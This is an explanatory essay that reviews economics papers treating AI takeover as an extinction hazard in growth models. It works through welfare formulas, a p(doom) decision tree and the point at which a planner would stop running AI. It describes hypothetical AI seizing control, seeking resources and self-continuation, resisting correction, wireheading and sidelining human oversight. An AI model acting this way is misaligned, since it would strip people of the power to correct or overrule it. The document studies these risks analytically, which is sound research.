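# AI Takeover as an Extinction Hazard in Economic Growth Models, and What People Would Pay for Alignment Research

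## What does it mean to treat extinction as a hazard in a growth model?

Economic growth theory studies how a society's consumption rises over decades and centuries, and how much the society should consume now rather than invest for later. The standard models assume that the society lasts forever. In the 2020s, a few economists dropped that assumption for artificial intelligence because they wanted to account for both the chance that it might raise growth several-fold and the chance that it might end the human species. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses simple growth models to work out when a society should keep using such a technology and when it should stop. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) considers a benevolent social planner, an imaginary decision maker who acts on behalf of everyone. It examines how much extinction risk the planner would tolerate in exchange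 for faster growth after an AI takeover, and how much the planner would pay to eliminate that risk.

Transformative AI does every economically valuable task better than people and so could automate all labour. In an AI takeover, AI makes the decisive choices and people can no longer overrule it. The AI need not be hostile or conscious. Aligned AI pursues the long-run flourishing of humanity. "Aligned" here describes an AI's goals, whereas in discussions of present-day chatbots "alignment" often means only that a system seldom gives unwanted answers. Corrigible AI also lets its goals be corrected as circumstances change, and keeps them intact while it improves itself. AI safety researchers usually mean correction by people. People can no longer correct the AI after a takeover, so for Growiec and Prettner a corrigible AI must revise its own picture of human welfare as it learns new facts. An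 AI that is aligned at first but cannot revise that picture may still cause extinction decades later, which is one reason the models need a way to spread risk over time.

### Welfare, hazard and survival

Take first a world without risk. A representative person, who stands in for everyone, consumes c(t) at time t and gets utility u(c(t)) from it, utility being a number for her wellbeing. Welfare is the sum of all her future utility, with later years counting for less:

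W = ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c(t)) dt, from t = 0 to infinity.

The discount rate ρ is the yearly rate at which future wellbeing counts for less because it is later. At ρ = 2%, wellbeing fifty years from now has 37% of the weight of the same wellbeing today. If utility stays at a constant level u, the integral equals u/ρ, which at 2% is 50u, so an infinite future is worth as much as fifty undiscounted years. Government discount rates, which apply to money rather than wellbeing, are usually higher because they also allow for future people being richer and getting less from an extra pound.

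Now let humanity face some chance of extinction. The extinction hazard m(t) is the chance per unit of time that humanity goes extinct at time t, given that it has survived until then. The survival probability M(t) is the chance that it is still alive at time t. Over a short interval dt, a fraction m(t)dt of the remaining survival probability disappears, so M falls at the rate m(t)M(t). Starting from M(0) = 1, that gives

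M(t) = exp(−∫ m(s) ds), with the integral running from 0 to t.

Growiec and Prettner multiply each year's utility by the chance that anyone is there to enjoy it:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) M(t) u(c(t)) dt.

With a constant extinction hazard m, the probability of surviving to time t is M(t) = e^(−mt). Multiplying this by the discount factor e^(−ρt) gives e^(−(ρ+m)t), so the hazard has the same effect as raising the discount rate from ρ to ρ + m. Someone who discounts the future at 2% a year and expects a 1% yearly chance of extinction will rank any two consumption plans the same way as someone who discounts at 3% and is sure of survival.

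With those figures and constant utility, the formulas imply that humanity survives to year 50 with probability e^(−0.5), or 61%, and to year 100 with probability 37%. Its expected remaining time is 1/m, or 100 years. The hazard reduces welfare by a third, from 50u to u/0.03, or 33.3u.

A one-off chance p of extinction can reduce welfare by the same amount. If humanity faces the risk today and is safe forever after if it survives, welfare is (1 − p) × 50u, or 33.3u when p is one in three. In general, with constant utility, a perpetual hazard m reduces welfare as much as a one-off risk of m/(ρ + m), so the one-off risk equivalent to a given hazard depends heavily on patience.

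| Discount rate ρ | Welfare without risk | Welfare with m = 1% a year | One-off risk with the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 500u | 83.3u | 83% |
| 1% | 100u | 50u | 50% |
| 2% | 50u | 33.3u | 33% |
| 3% | 33.3u | 25u | 25% |
| 5% | 20u | 16.7u | 17% |

The first and last rows use the two ends of Growiec and Prettner's range of discount rates. A 1% hazard is a catastrophe for a patient planner but a fairly moderate loss for an impatient one. People can easily miss this difference when they quote a single probability of doom without a date.

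Jones models both kinds of risk and uses δ for each. In his first model, society runs the AI for T periods and survives with probability e^(−δT), so δ is a hazard, though he simplifies by letting all the growth and risk arrive at once. In his second model, δ is the one-off chance that everyone dies on the day society adopts the technology. Growiec and Prettner say their approach differs from Jones's mainly in allowing for delayed extinction.

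The hazard can change over time, and over long horizons its path matters more than its level. With any constant hazard m above zero, extinction is eventually certain, because the survival probability e^(−mt) goes to zero. If the hazard fades quickly enough, there is a chance that humanity survives forever. Suppose it starts at 1% a year and shrinks by 2% a year. The hazards of all future years then add up to 0.5, so humanity survives forever with probability e^(−0.5), again 61%. Growiec and Prettner mention an intermediate case in which the survival probability falls like 1/t, so extinction is certain but the expected lifespan is infinite.

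A hazard is equivalent to a higher discount rate only if the choice under study doesn't change the hazard. Growiec and Prettner use this equivalence for background dangers such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and pandemics, where it works well. If natural causes alone would give humanity a few hundred thousand more years, as they suggest, the natural hazard is a few ten-thousandths of a percent a year, which is negligible next to a ρ of 2%. But developing AI changes both growth and the hazard, so the planner has to compare two paths of utility, each with its own effective discount rate, instead of using a single value of ρ + m for both.

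Population growth also affects the discount rate. If the planner counts the wellbeing of everyone alive and the population grows at rate n, the discount rate becomes ρ − n. In Jones's version, ordinary deaths raise the effective rate and births lower it.

### The utility function and its ceiling

Faster growth means more consumption, so the models also need a rule for how much wellbeing extra consumption brings. Both papers use the standard one, which economists call constant relative risk aversion. In Jones's notation it is

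u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

The parameter γ (θ in Growiec and Prettner) is risk aversion, or how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The utility of one more dollar is proportional to c^(−γ), where c is consumption. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar adds half as much utility if γ = 1 and a quarter as much if γ = 2.

Utility has a ceiling only when γ is above 1. The exponent 1 − γ is then negative, so the consumption term shrinks towards zero as c grows, and total utility can never rise above ū. With γ = 2, for instance, utility is ū − 1/c. Doubling consumption from 1 to 2 adds 0.5, and all further increases together add less than another 0.5.

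Growiec and Prettner measure consumption C in multiples of a bare subsistence level and write utility as (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ). This is Jones's function with ū = 1/(γ − 1), which is the ceiling on utility. The table gives this ceiling for the four levels of risk aversion they consider (arithmetic).

| Risk aversion γ | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 9.9 | 23.1 | none |
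| 1 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 | none |
| 1.5 | 1.37 | 1.80 | 1.94 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1 |

If γ = 1, a person at ten times subsistence who becomes a hundred times richer triples her utility. If γ = 2, her utility rises by only 11%, because she already had nine tenths of the maximum utility that consumption can give her. The units differ from row to row, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

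The ceiling also caps the value of the whole future at ū/ρ, so even what Jones calls a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite, is worth no more than that. Without the ceiling, the welfare integral is finite only if the discount rate ρ is greater than (1 − γ)g, where g is the growth rate of consumption. With γ = 0.7 and growth of 30% a year, ρ would have to exceed 9%, well above anything in Growiec and Prettner's range. If welfare can be infinite, a planner will accept any gamble short of certain extinction, a result that is due more to the utility function than to AI. Jones finds this kind of result unappealing and prefers γ above 1, as do many macroeconomists.

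Growth also changes how much welfare a given hazard destroys. In another arithmetic example, utility starts at 6, with c = 1 and ρ = 2%, and a 1% hazard lasts forever. With logarithmic utility and 2% growth, the hazard destroys 36.5% of welfare, slightly more than the third it destroyed when utility was constant. At 10% growth it destroys 43%, because much more of the value lies in later years that humanity may not reach. With γ = 2 and the same 10% growth, the loss is 34%, because utility can only climb from 6 to 7 and the later years are hardly better than the early ones.

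Growiec and Prettner acknowledge a weakness in this function. A single parameter sets how much people dislike uneven consumption over time, how much they dislike gambles over consumption, and, in these models, how willing humanity is to risk its existence for wealth. These attitudes don't obviously go together. Epstein-Zin-Weil preferences, which are more general, would separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to timing. Growiec and Prettner leave them to future work and ask readers to treat their numbers with caution.

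### Why the utility of being dead needs a value

In an ordinary growth model, the constant ū doesn't affect any decision, so most textbooks leave it out. Adding 5 to everyone's utility in every year, for example, raises the welfare of every plan by the same amount.

This is no longer true once the integral includes a survival probability. The added 5 now counts only in years when humanity exists, so it raises W by 5/(ρ + m), which depends on the hazard. The level of utility therefore affects the choice between a safe path and a dangerous one. That choice depends on the difference in utility between being alive and being dead, which can't be calculated unless both values are fixed.

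Leaving out the constant ū leads to absurd results. With γ = 2 and c = 1, utility is −1 a year, so a safe future is worth −50 at ρ = 2%. Adding a 1% extinction hazard raises welfare to −33.3. The planner would welcome extinction because the formula assigns negative utility to a good life.

Jones sets the utility of death at zero, which is harmless by itself because one point on a utility scale can always be chosen freely. He then chooses ū to make the utility of life positive and of the right size, based on what people pay to reduce their risk of death. From this he infers that a year of life in the United States is worth about six years of average consumption. Growiec and Prettner also give death a utility of zero, but they set the utility of life to zero at subsistence, C = 1, below which a person dies. Both approaches avoid making death better than life, but they imply different values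 of life at a given income, and so different losses from extinction.

### From uncertain lifetimes to the Stern Review

Economists used survival probabilities for individual people long before they applied them to the species. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, added an uncertain date of death to the theory of how a person spreads consumption over her life. Barro and Friedman (1977), in *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, used a discrete version of one of Yaari's cases to show that an older argument for discounting the future, that a person may not live to use her savings, fails when people can buy fair insurance and annuities.

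An annuity pays its owner only while she lives. Suppose the market interest rate is zero and she has a 1% chance of dying within the year. A dollar in a fair annuity then returns about $1.01 if she survives, because the survivors share what the dead leave in the pool. She gives next year's utility 1% less weight, but next year's consumption is also 1% cheaper. The two effects cancel, so she plans for the same consumption every year, as she would if she knew when she was going to die.

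No such contract can exist against extinction. If humanity dies out, nobody is left to collect, and if it survives, nobody has died early and left money in the pool for the others. The planner's problem that Growiec and Prettner set up reflects this, since M(t) multiplies utility but does not appear in the resource constraint, which requires only that people either consume output or invest it. Survival risk therefore need not affect when an insured person consumes, but the extra discount applies in full to a society facing a hazard that it cannot reduce.

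The best-known use of an extinction chance in policy is the Stern Review, Nicholas Stern's 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change. Stern's team judged it indefensible to give future people's wellbeing less weight merely because it comes later, at least where present actions do them large and practically irreversible harm. The remaining reason to give it less weight was the chance that those people would never exist. *Intergenerational wealth transfers and social discounting* (Lowe 2008), written for the Treasury, explains that the Review allowed 0.1% a year for human extinction. This was an estimate, the lowest nonzero percentage that can be written to one decimal place, and the Review argued that it was generous.

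At a hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a century and an expected future of 1,000 years, but only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. Because the Review set pure impatience to zero, only the extinction hazard kept the total value of a constant wellbeing of u per year finite, at 1,000u. Halving the hazard doubles this total, but raises welfare by 2.4% for a planner who discounts by a further 2% a year for impatience (own calculation).

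The Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, has a similar-looking term of 1% for catastrophic risk. Lowe explains that this term also covers unforeseen changes in political priorities, the economy and technology, any of which could make an ordinary public project worthless without threatening human survival. The 1% is therefore not a tenfold higher estimate of extinction risk.

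Stern's calculation takes the chance of extinction as given and uses it to help determine how much weight climate damage in the far future should get. The AI papers use the same mathematics for a risk that people create and might pay to reduce.

### Extinction and individual death

Borrowing the mathematics of individual death means assuming that the certain death of 10% of the population is equivalent to a 10% chance of human extinction. Jones points out that his planner regards them this way because each person faces a 10% chance of dying in either case. The equivalence also holds for future generations, because births in his model are a fixed percentage of the population. If a tenth of the people die today, every later generation is a tenth smaller, so the expected loss is the same as under a 10% chance of extinction.

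Jones notes that many people would reject this, and that a stronger aversion to extinction could lead to more cautious answers. Growiec and Prettner offer a reason for this stronger aversion. Humanity can recover from individual deaths because the survivors can have children, but it can't recover if everyone dies at once. They also cite evolutionary theory, in which natural selection favours more aversion to risks that strike a whole population together than to equal risks that strike its members separately.

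They keep the standard formula, arguing that any systematic extra weight on extinction would add to ρ, and that they already try a range of values for ρ. This seems to work only if the extra weight is a fixed percentage a year and applies whether or not society develops AI. But suppose people treat every percentage point of extinction risk as though it were three. The extra weight then applies only to the dangerous option of developing AI, and no single change in ρ can reproduce it. A higher ρ may even have the opposite effect, because it makes a planner care less about an extinction a hundred years away. With constant utility, the years after the first century make up 13.5% of the value of the future at a 2% discount rate and 0.7% at 5%.

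## How is an AI takeover written into the model?

The welfare formula needs a path for consumption and a path for the survival probability. Growiec and Prettner make both depend on whether AI takes over. In their model, a takeover can raise growth from under 2% a year to 30% or more, and it is the only way AI can cause human extinction. The planner therefore can't get the fast growth without risking extinction, and most of their results depend on this.

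### Hardware, software and the human bottleneck

The growth side comes from earlier work by Growiec. Growiec (2026), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, divides everything that goes into production into hardware, which performs physical actions, and software, which supplies the instructions for them. A baker's hands and oven are hardware, while her recipe and her sense of when the bread is done are software. Output is

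Y = F(X, S),

where X is hardware and S is software. Production needs both, and more of one is a poor substitute for the other. A second oven is no use to a bakery where nobody knows how to bake.

Once machines do almost all the physical work, hardware is simply the stock of machines, K. Software is

S = A(hN + ψχK).

Here hN is human thinking, the number of people N times their average skill h. Digital software is ψχK, where χ is the share of machines that are computers and ψ is the efficiency of the algorithms they run. Technology, A, multiplies both.

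The plus sign is valid only if computers can replace people in every thinking task. Until they can, some tasks need a person however many computers there are, so software grows only as fast as AhN. Output is then about F(K, AhN), the standard formula for an industrial economy. Adding machines soon stops raising output, and long-run growth depends on technology making each person's thinking more productive. Growiec and Prettner use historical data to put growth in this case at 1.75% a year.

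With full automation, human thinking becomes a negligible part of the total as computers accumulate. Hardware and software both grow in proportion to K, and so does output:

Y ≈ aK,

where a is the output that each unit of capital produces in a year. Better technology can't raise a forever, because software eventually becomes so plentiful that only hardware is scarce.

In the extreme case, output equals the smaller of hardware and software, so 100 units of each produce an output of 100. If all the software comes from people, doubling the number of machines leaves output at 100. If it comes from computers, doubling the machines also doubles the software, and output rises to 200. Society can increase the number of computers per person every year, but not the number of brains.

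If each unit of capital produces a units of output a year, a share s of output goes into new machines, and a share d of the old ones wears out each year, capital and output both grow at the rate sa − d. When half of output goes into new machines and 5% of the old ones wear out, growth of 30% requires each unit of capital to produce 0.7 units of output a year. Growiec and Prettner assume their growth rates rather than deriving them from figures like these. They assume that output would come to grow about as fast as computing power, whose growth they put at 20–30% a year, and they test rates from 5% to 40%. They also assume that energy and the other things computers need will keep up. *Existential Risk from Transformative AI* (Growiec 2024) reports that world output doubles every 20 to 30 years, while the capacity to send, store and process digital data doubles every two or three.

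Over a few decades the different rates lead to very different levels of consumption (arithmetic, with continuous growth).

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Consumption after 50 years, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75% | 40 years | 2.4 |
| 5% | 14 years | 12 |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 22,000 |
| 30% | 2.3 years | 3.3 million |
| 40% | 1.7 years | 485 million |

### Does explosive growth need a takeover?

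Growiec and Prettner argue that full automation of the economy entails an AI takeover. Production also depends on managing firms, governing states and commanding armies. If people keep these tasks, they remain the bottleneck, because they think orders of magnitude more slowly than the machines. Full automation therefore requires AI to make all the decisions in these tasks too, which amounts to a takeover.

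Growiec and Prettner expect people to hand over many decisions voluntarily. A firm that lets AI decide will cut costs, and its competitors will have to follow or lose their customers. Armies face the same pressure. A drone that picks its own targets reacts faster than one that waits for an operator, and it keeps working when the enemy jams the radio link. An AI might also take control that nobody gave it, since staying switched on and acquiring resources are useful for almost any goal. Growiec and Prettner expect a single AI to end up in charge, because software is free to copy and small leads in intelligence would grow. They treat the takeover as irreversible because AI's abilities would keep growing much faster than people's.

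The step from automation to takeover seems weaker to me than the step from automation to growth. People can delegate decisions and keep the power to reverse them, just as shareholders can leave every decision to a company's managers and still dismiss them. The power to overrule AI slows production only when people use it, or when AI has to wait for their approval. Growiec's example of AI without a takeover is the "enslaved god" described by the physicist Max Tegmark, a superhuman AI that people control.

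Growiec and Prettner also report that growth can explode if AI fully automates research alone, without automating production. People could then go on running firms and governments while A grew very fast. Output would still be about F(K, AhN) but would grow quickly because A multiplies human thinking. This requires technology to make a minister or a general more productive at the same rate as everyone else, which is doubtful. Better tools can help a parliament prepare for a debate, but they probably can't halve its length every two or three years.

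Even without explosive growth, the gains could be large. Suppose AI does 99% of the thinking tasks in a production process almost instantly, and people take as long as before to do the remaining 1%. The process then runs 100 times faster. If this change takes 30 years, it works out to about 15% of extra growth a year over that period, after which growth returns to its old rate. A planner with γ = 2 would by then be so close to the ceiling on her utility that a growth explosion would add almost nothing to it.

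Growiec and Prettner respond to all such proposals by arguing that human control wouldn't last. As long as people slow the economy down, somebody can profit by removing them from decisions, and sooner or later somebody will. This may well be right, but it is a claim about how likely a takeover is, and it doesn't show that large gains are impossible without one.

The dispute affects Growiec and Prettner's numbers. They expect AI without a takeover to raise growth somewhat, but their welfare calculations assume 1.75% growth both in that case and in a world where transformative AI never arrives. If AI that people still controlled could produce 5% growth, the safe option would be worth more, and the planner would accept less risk in exchange for a takeover than they calculate.

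### The decision tree

In 2024 Growiec described the risk with only two probabilities, that superhuman general AI arrives and that its goals are misaligned. He thought the first might be close to one without a change in policy, and that a misaligned, power-seeking AI would almost certainly cause a disaster. He discussed corrigibility, in the usual sense of people being able to correct an AI, as one of several unsolved problems, but did not model it formally.

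Growiec and Prettner replace the two probabilities with four, each of which assumes that the tree has reached that point:

- p1 is the chance that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period.
- p2 is the chance that it takes over, if it arrives.
- p3 is the chance that it is misaligned, if it takes over.
- p4 is the chance that it is not corrigible, if it is aligned when it takes over.

Doom follows if the AI is misaligned from the start, or if it is aligned but not corrigible. Adding the two probabilities gives

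p(doom) = p1p2p3 + p1p2(1 − p3)p4.

Growiec's earlier version is the special case in which every AI that arrives takes over (p2 = 1) and every aligned AI is corrigible (p4 = 0).

The numbers in the following example are purely illustrative. Let p1 = 80%, p2 = 50%, p3 = 20% and p4 = 25%.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't arrive | 1 − 0.8 | 20% |
| AI arrives but doesn't take over | 0.8 × 0.5 | 40% |
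| Takeover by misaligned AI | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 8% |
| Takeover by aligned AI that isn't corrigible | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 | 8% |
| Takeover by aligned and corrigible AI | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 | 24% |

So p(doom) is 16% overall and 40% if a takeover happens. Growiec and Prettner call the last outcome cornucopia. It is the only outcome with explosive growth and no AI extinction risk.

Preventing a takeover reduces p(doom) in proportion, so halving p2 halves p(doom) to 8%. Halving p3 reduces it only to 13%, because a quarter of the AIs that are now aligned still fail later. If no AI were corrigible (p4 = 1), perfect initial alignment wouldn't reduce p(doom), although it could postpone extinction.

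The tree also treats every failure as fatal. An AI whose goals are slightly wrong counts as doom, and so does an aligned AI that can't correct itself, even if it never needs to. Someone who thinks humanity could survive some of these cases would need lower values for p3 and p4, reading them as the chances of a fatal failure.

People who give a p(doom) usually mean the chance of extinction this century, but the period in the formula limits only when AI can arrive. If that period runs to 2100, an AI that takes over in 2090 and causes extinction in 2140 counts towards the formula's p(doom) but not the usual one.

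### The five failure modes

The survival function M(t) depends on both the probability of doom and when extinction happens. Growiec and Prettner describe five ways a takeover can go wrong, measuring time from the takeover.

| Failure mode | Survival probability M(t) | Expected time until extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't care about people | 0 from the start | none |
| Its goal omits something people need | 1 until AI can remove it, then 0 | the date of removal |
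| Its goal includes something lethal | 1 until AI produces it, then 0 | the date of production |
| Side effects of growth mount up | falls smoothly towards 0 | finite |
| AI stops working | 1 until it stops, then uncertain | uncertain |

In the **indifference** scenario, the AI maximises something that has nothing to do with human consumption. The usual example is paperclips, and Growiec and Prettner add a language model that writes a never-ending novel to get better at predicting each next word. The AI uses up the energy and materials people need to live, and Growiec and Prettner assume everyone dies immediately.

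**A goal that omits something people need.** This mode comes from work by the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Suppose people need two kinds of goods, C1 and C2, and the AI's goal includes only C1. C2 might be fresh water, oxygen or a survivable temperature. Producing C2 uses resources without advancing the AI's goal, so the AI cuts it to the lowest level it can. At first the AI may be unable to produce C1 without C2, in which case people live well until it discovers how. They die once C2 falls below what they need to survive, even if it never reaches zero.

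**A goal that includes something lethal.** Here the AI defines human consumption too broadly, so it counts a deadly good as a benefit. Growiec and Prettner's examples include a new drug that causes bliss and addiction, a highly transmissible virus and a self-replicating nanobot. The good may be a luxury that the AI produces only when the economy is rich enough, in which case faster growth means it is produced sooner. If production starts when output reaches 1,000 times today's level, that takes 138 years at 5% growth and 23 years at 30% (own calculation).

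**Mounting side effects.** The AI's goals may be right at first, but it doesn't foresee all the consequences of very fast growth. Growiec and Prettner mention events that could set off a catastrophe, such as nuclear war, and the slow build-up of threats to human bodies, such as pollution. They also include threats to human minds, such as the loss of purpose when people have nothing left to decide. They expect a corrigible AI to notice the danger and spend resources to reduce it, whereas an AI with locked-in values may carry on.

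In this mode the extinction hazard rises with consumption. In one version it rises by the same amount each year, which makes the survival probability fall slowly at first and then much faster. If the hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.02 percentage points a year, it reaches 1% a year after 50 years, and humanity has a 78% chance of surviving until then. After 100 years the hazard is 2% a year and the chance of survival is 37%. The expected time until extinction is 89 years (own calculation). Growiec and Prettner also try a version in which the hazard levels off, where extinction is still certain eventually but can take far longer.

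**AI stops working.** An AI might find a way to give itself unlimited reward without pursuing its goal (wireheading), or it might expect a future so bad by its own standards that it switches itself off. By then people depend on it and can't operate the factories it has built. They have to rebuild what they can with their own labour, perhaps with primitive technology and amid violent conflict. Growiec and Prettner don't give a survival function for this mode because they think humanity may or may not survive. The simplest choice would be to have M(t) drop from 1 to some q between 0 and 1 when the AI stops. A full calculation, which they don't run, would also have to lower the survivors' consumption.

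In their calculations, indifference causes immediate extinction, and either kind of faulty goal causes extinction at a known date T. Until then, people enjoy the full benefit of the faster growth. In reality, nobody would know the date in advance. If the chance of a fatal discovery is a constant 1% a year, averaging over all possible dates gives M(t) = e^(−0.01t), the same as a constant extinction hazard of 1%. A sudden failure on an unknown date therefore also counts as a hazard in the welfare formula, even though each possible history contains only one sharp drop.

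### How the tree differs from Jones's single risk

Jones doesn't ask whether an AI takes over or why it fails, and his second model has only the one-off risk on the day of adoption. This makes a difference under the illustrative probabilities above, where a takeover leads to doom with a probability of 40%, with 20% immediate and 20% from AIs that are aligned but not corrigible. If the latter cause extinction after 50 years, M(t) is 0.8 for the first 50 years and 0.6 after that.

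With constant utility, an immediate risk of 40% destroys 40% of the value of the future at any discount rate. If half of that risk comes 50 years later, the loss falls to 27% at ρ = 2% but only to 38% at ρ = 0.2% (own calculation). The delay therefore matters a lot to an impatient planner but very little to a patient one, who could use Jones's simpler version without much error.

Jones's approach has the advantage that his single number can cover extinction from any use of AI, and it doesn't rest on the claim that fast growth requires a takeover. The tree leaves out some dangers because they don't fit any of its branches.

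### Misuse, shared control and disempowerment

The most obvious omission is deliberate misuse of AI as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen. Growiec and Prettner leave out both misuse and accidents, and say that the total risk from AI must therefore be greater than in their analysis. That is true, but whether misuse should make the planner more reluctant to accept a takeover depends on which branch of the tree it affects more. People can misuse an AI that hasn't taken over, and the tree includes no AI risk in the branch without a takeover. If misuse created an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year there, that branch would lose almost 5% of its value at ρ = 2% with constant utility, and a takeover would look less bad by comparison. An aligned AI in charge might even prevent such attacks.

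Another simplification is that only one AI takes over. Growiec and Prettner say that a lasting balance of power between several AIs would be bad for people too, but they don't model it.

The tree also doesn't distinguish between different kinds of aligned AI, although philosophers and economists disagree about what a benevolent ruler should maximise. Maximising total wellbeing might lead to an enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living. Maximising average wellbeing might lead to a small population, and Growiec and Prettner warn that an AI's methods for achieving this could range from birth control to killing. They accept that an AI aligned in principle could produce a dystopia for many people. The formula for p(doom) doesn't include these cases unless someone counts them as misalignment.

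Permanent disempowerment is the hardest case to fit into the model. People might survive under an AI's rule the way animals survive in a zoo, with no prospect of regaining control. Growiec and Prettner count this as doom alongside extinction, so p(doom) is the probability of either. But their welfare formula has only one survival probability, and utility is zero if doom occurs. The calculations therefore treat disempowered people as if they were dead, even if they are well fed.

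Without this rule, the formula would be wrong in the opposite direction. Utility depends only on consumption, so people who lost all control but kept their living standards would lose no welfare, and they would gain if the AI made them richer. Growiec and Prettner could avoid both extremes by giving life under AI rule its own utility. If that life were worth half as much as the life people would otherwise have had, disempowerment would be half as bad as extinction at the same date. If that life involved enough suffering, its utility would be negative and disempowerment would be worse than extinction.

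## How much extinction risk would people accept for faster growth?

In Jones's first model, society can switch on an AI that makes consumption grow at rate g, but humanity faces an extinction hazard m for as long as the AI runs. The planner chooses only T, the number of years to run it. In the model, all the growth and risk occur at once, and the survivors then consume a constant amount forever.

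### When to switch the AI off

Running the AI for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT) and leaves a survival probability of e^(−mT). Expected welfare is therefore

W(T) = e^(−mT) × u(c₀e^(gT))/ρ,

where c₀ is consumption today. One more year of AI raises consumption by a fraction g, which adds g × u′(c)c to yearly utility, where u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. It also destroys a fraction m of everything, which costs m × u(c). The planner should carry on until the gain equals the loss, so that g × u′(c)c = m × u(c). Rearranging gives Jones's rule:

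v(c*) = g/m, where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c).

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of current consumption, and c* is the level of consumption at which to stop. The discount rate cancels because the gain and the loss both last forever.

Jones considers 10% growth with a 1% yearly extinction risk, so g/m is 10. He sets v, the value of life relative to consumption, at 6 for the average American today. The first year of AI therefore brings growth worth 10% of consumption and a risk equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, so the planner uses AI. As people get richer, an extra dollar means less to them, so v rises. The planner stops using AI when v reaches 10.

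How soon this happens depends on risk aversion γ. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), v is 6 + log c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. For v to reach 10, log c has to rise by 4, which takes a 55-fold increase in consumption. With γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 1.57 times today's level.

| γ | AI runs for | Consumption rises to | Total extinction risk |
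|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2% |

American output per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. A planner with logarithmic utility would accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction in exchange for an increase about three times as large.

If the hazard is 2% a year instead, g/m is 5, which is below 6, so the planner never switches the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. Jones says he made up both hazards, and he stresses how much the answer changes between them. The time she runs the AI falls quickly but continuously as the hazard rises. With logarithmic utility, she runs it for 6.7 years at a hazard of 1.5%, accepting a total risk of 9.5%, and doesn't use it at all at 1.67% (own calculation).

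The rule works only when γ is at least 1. With γ = 0.7, v falls as people get richer, from 6 towards 3.3. Each year of AI then raises the utility from consumption by 3%, while a 2% hazard lowers the survival probability by only 2%. Expected welfare rises without limit the longer the AI runs, so the planner never switches it off, even though this makes extinction certain (own calculation). This is a good reason not to trust the model at low risk aversion.

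Jones expects poor people to be more willing to gamble than rich ones because v is lower at lower levels of consumption. With γ = 2, v is only 2.5 for someone who consumes half the American average, so she would try the AI at any hazard below 4% a year (own calculation).

### Growth without AI, and the option to wait

The first model has no growth when the AI is off, which makes AI look better than it should. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, written for effective altruists, the economist Tom Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2% a year whenever the AI isn't running. He also spreads the growth and the risk over time. With γ = 1.01, which makes utility nearly logarithmic, the time the AI should run falls from 37 years to 15.

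A short derivation shows why (own calculation). With logarithmic utility and ordinary growth g₀, the stopping rule becomes

v(c) + g₀/ρ = (g − g₀)/m.

The AI now adds 8 percentage points of growth instead of 10, so the right-hand side falls from 10 to 8. The new term on the left reflects the growth people would have had anyway, which extinction also destroys. Patience now matters because most of this lost growth lies in the future. In Jones's case of 10% growth and a 1% hazard, the AI should run for 15 years at ρ = 4%, for 10 years at ρ = 2%, and not at all at ρ = 1%. With γ = 2, the planner doesn't switch it on unless ρ is above 7%.

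Houlden calls the overall effect of ordinary growth modest. This seems right when AI brings 30% growth, which he also considers, because ordinary growth of 2% is small by comparison. But at Jones's 10% growth, ordinary growth lowers the risk that the planner accepts with γ = 2 from 4% to zero for any usual discount rate.

Houlden also lets the planner delay deploying the AI so that safety research can reduce the hazard, a possibility Jones mentions but doesn't model. In Houlden's first test, AI brings 30% growth, and a six-month pause cuts the yearly hazard from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises welfare only when risk aversion is low and either the discount rate is low or the hazard falls to 0.9%. At best, it makes the future 3.27% more valuable. In the cases where the pause doesn't raise welfare, it lowers it by around 0.4% at most, because the growth arrives later.

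He then lets the planner choose how long to pause, with the hazard falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In his original results, some planners pause for 5 or 13 years, which at the 10% rate lowers the hazard to 0.6% or 0.27%. Some planners with higher risk aversion do not pause at all.

On 14 August 2025, Houlden added a notice that the code used to calculate these optimal pauses contained an error. The code settled on a choice that was better than similar ones, but missed better choices that were less similar. With his new code, pausing is optimal in some cases where the old code gave no pause. He left the original table in place, so its results are unreliable.

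The correction matters for the cautious planner, whose best pause is about 15 years if γ = 2, v = 6, ρ = 2%, growth is 30% with AI and 2% without, and the hazard starts at 1% and falls by 10% for each year of waiting. This pause raises welfare by about 1% compared with starting at once (own calculation for both figures).

All of this assumes that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden says a pause alone is unlikely to do that and should come with investment in safety research. He leaves out uncertainty about how dangerous the AI is. Since extinction is irreversible, a pause could be worth more than he calculates if people use it to find out.

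### Why even infinite consumption is worth so little

Jones's second model offers only two choices, to adopt AI permanently or never. Adoption carries a one-off risk p of extinction on the first day, and growth then follows year by year. If W₀ is welfare without AI and W_AI is welfare with a safe AI, the planner adopts AI when (1 − p)W_AI is greater than W₀. The highest risk she accepts, or cutoff, is

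p* = 1 − W₀/W_AI.

In the model, consumption grows at 2% a year without AI. With AI, it either grows at 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately in a singularity. The effective discount rate is 2%, half from impatience net of births and half from ordinary deaths.

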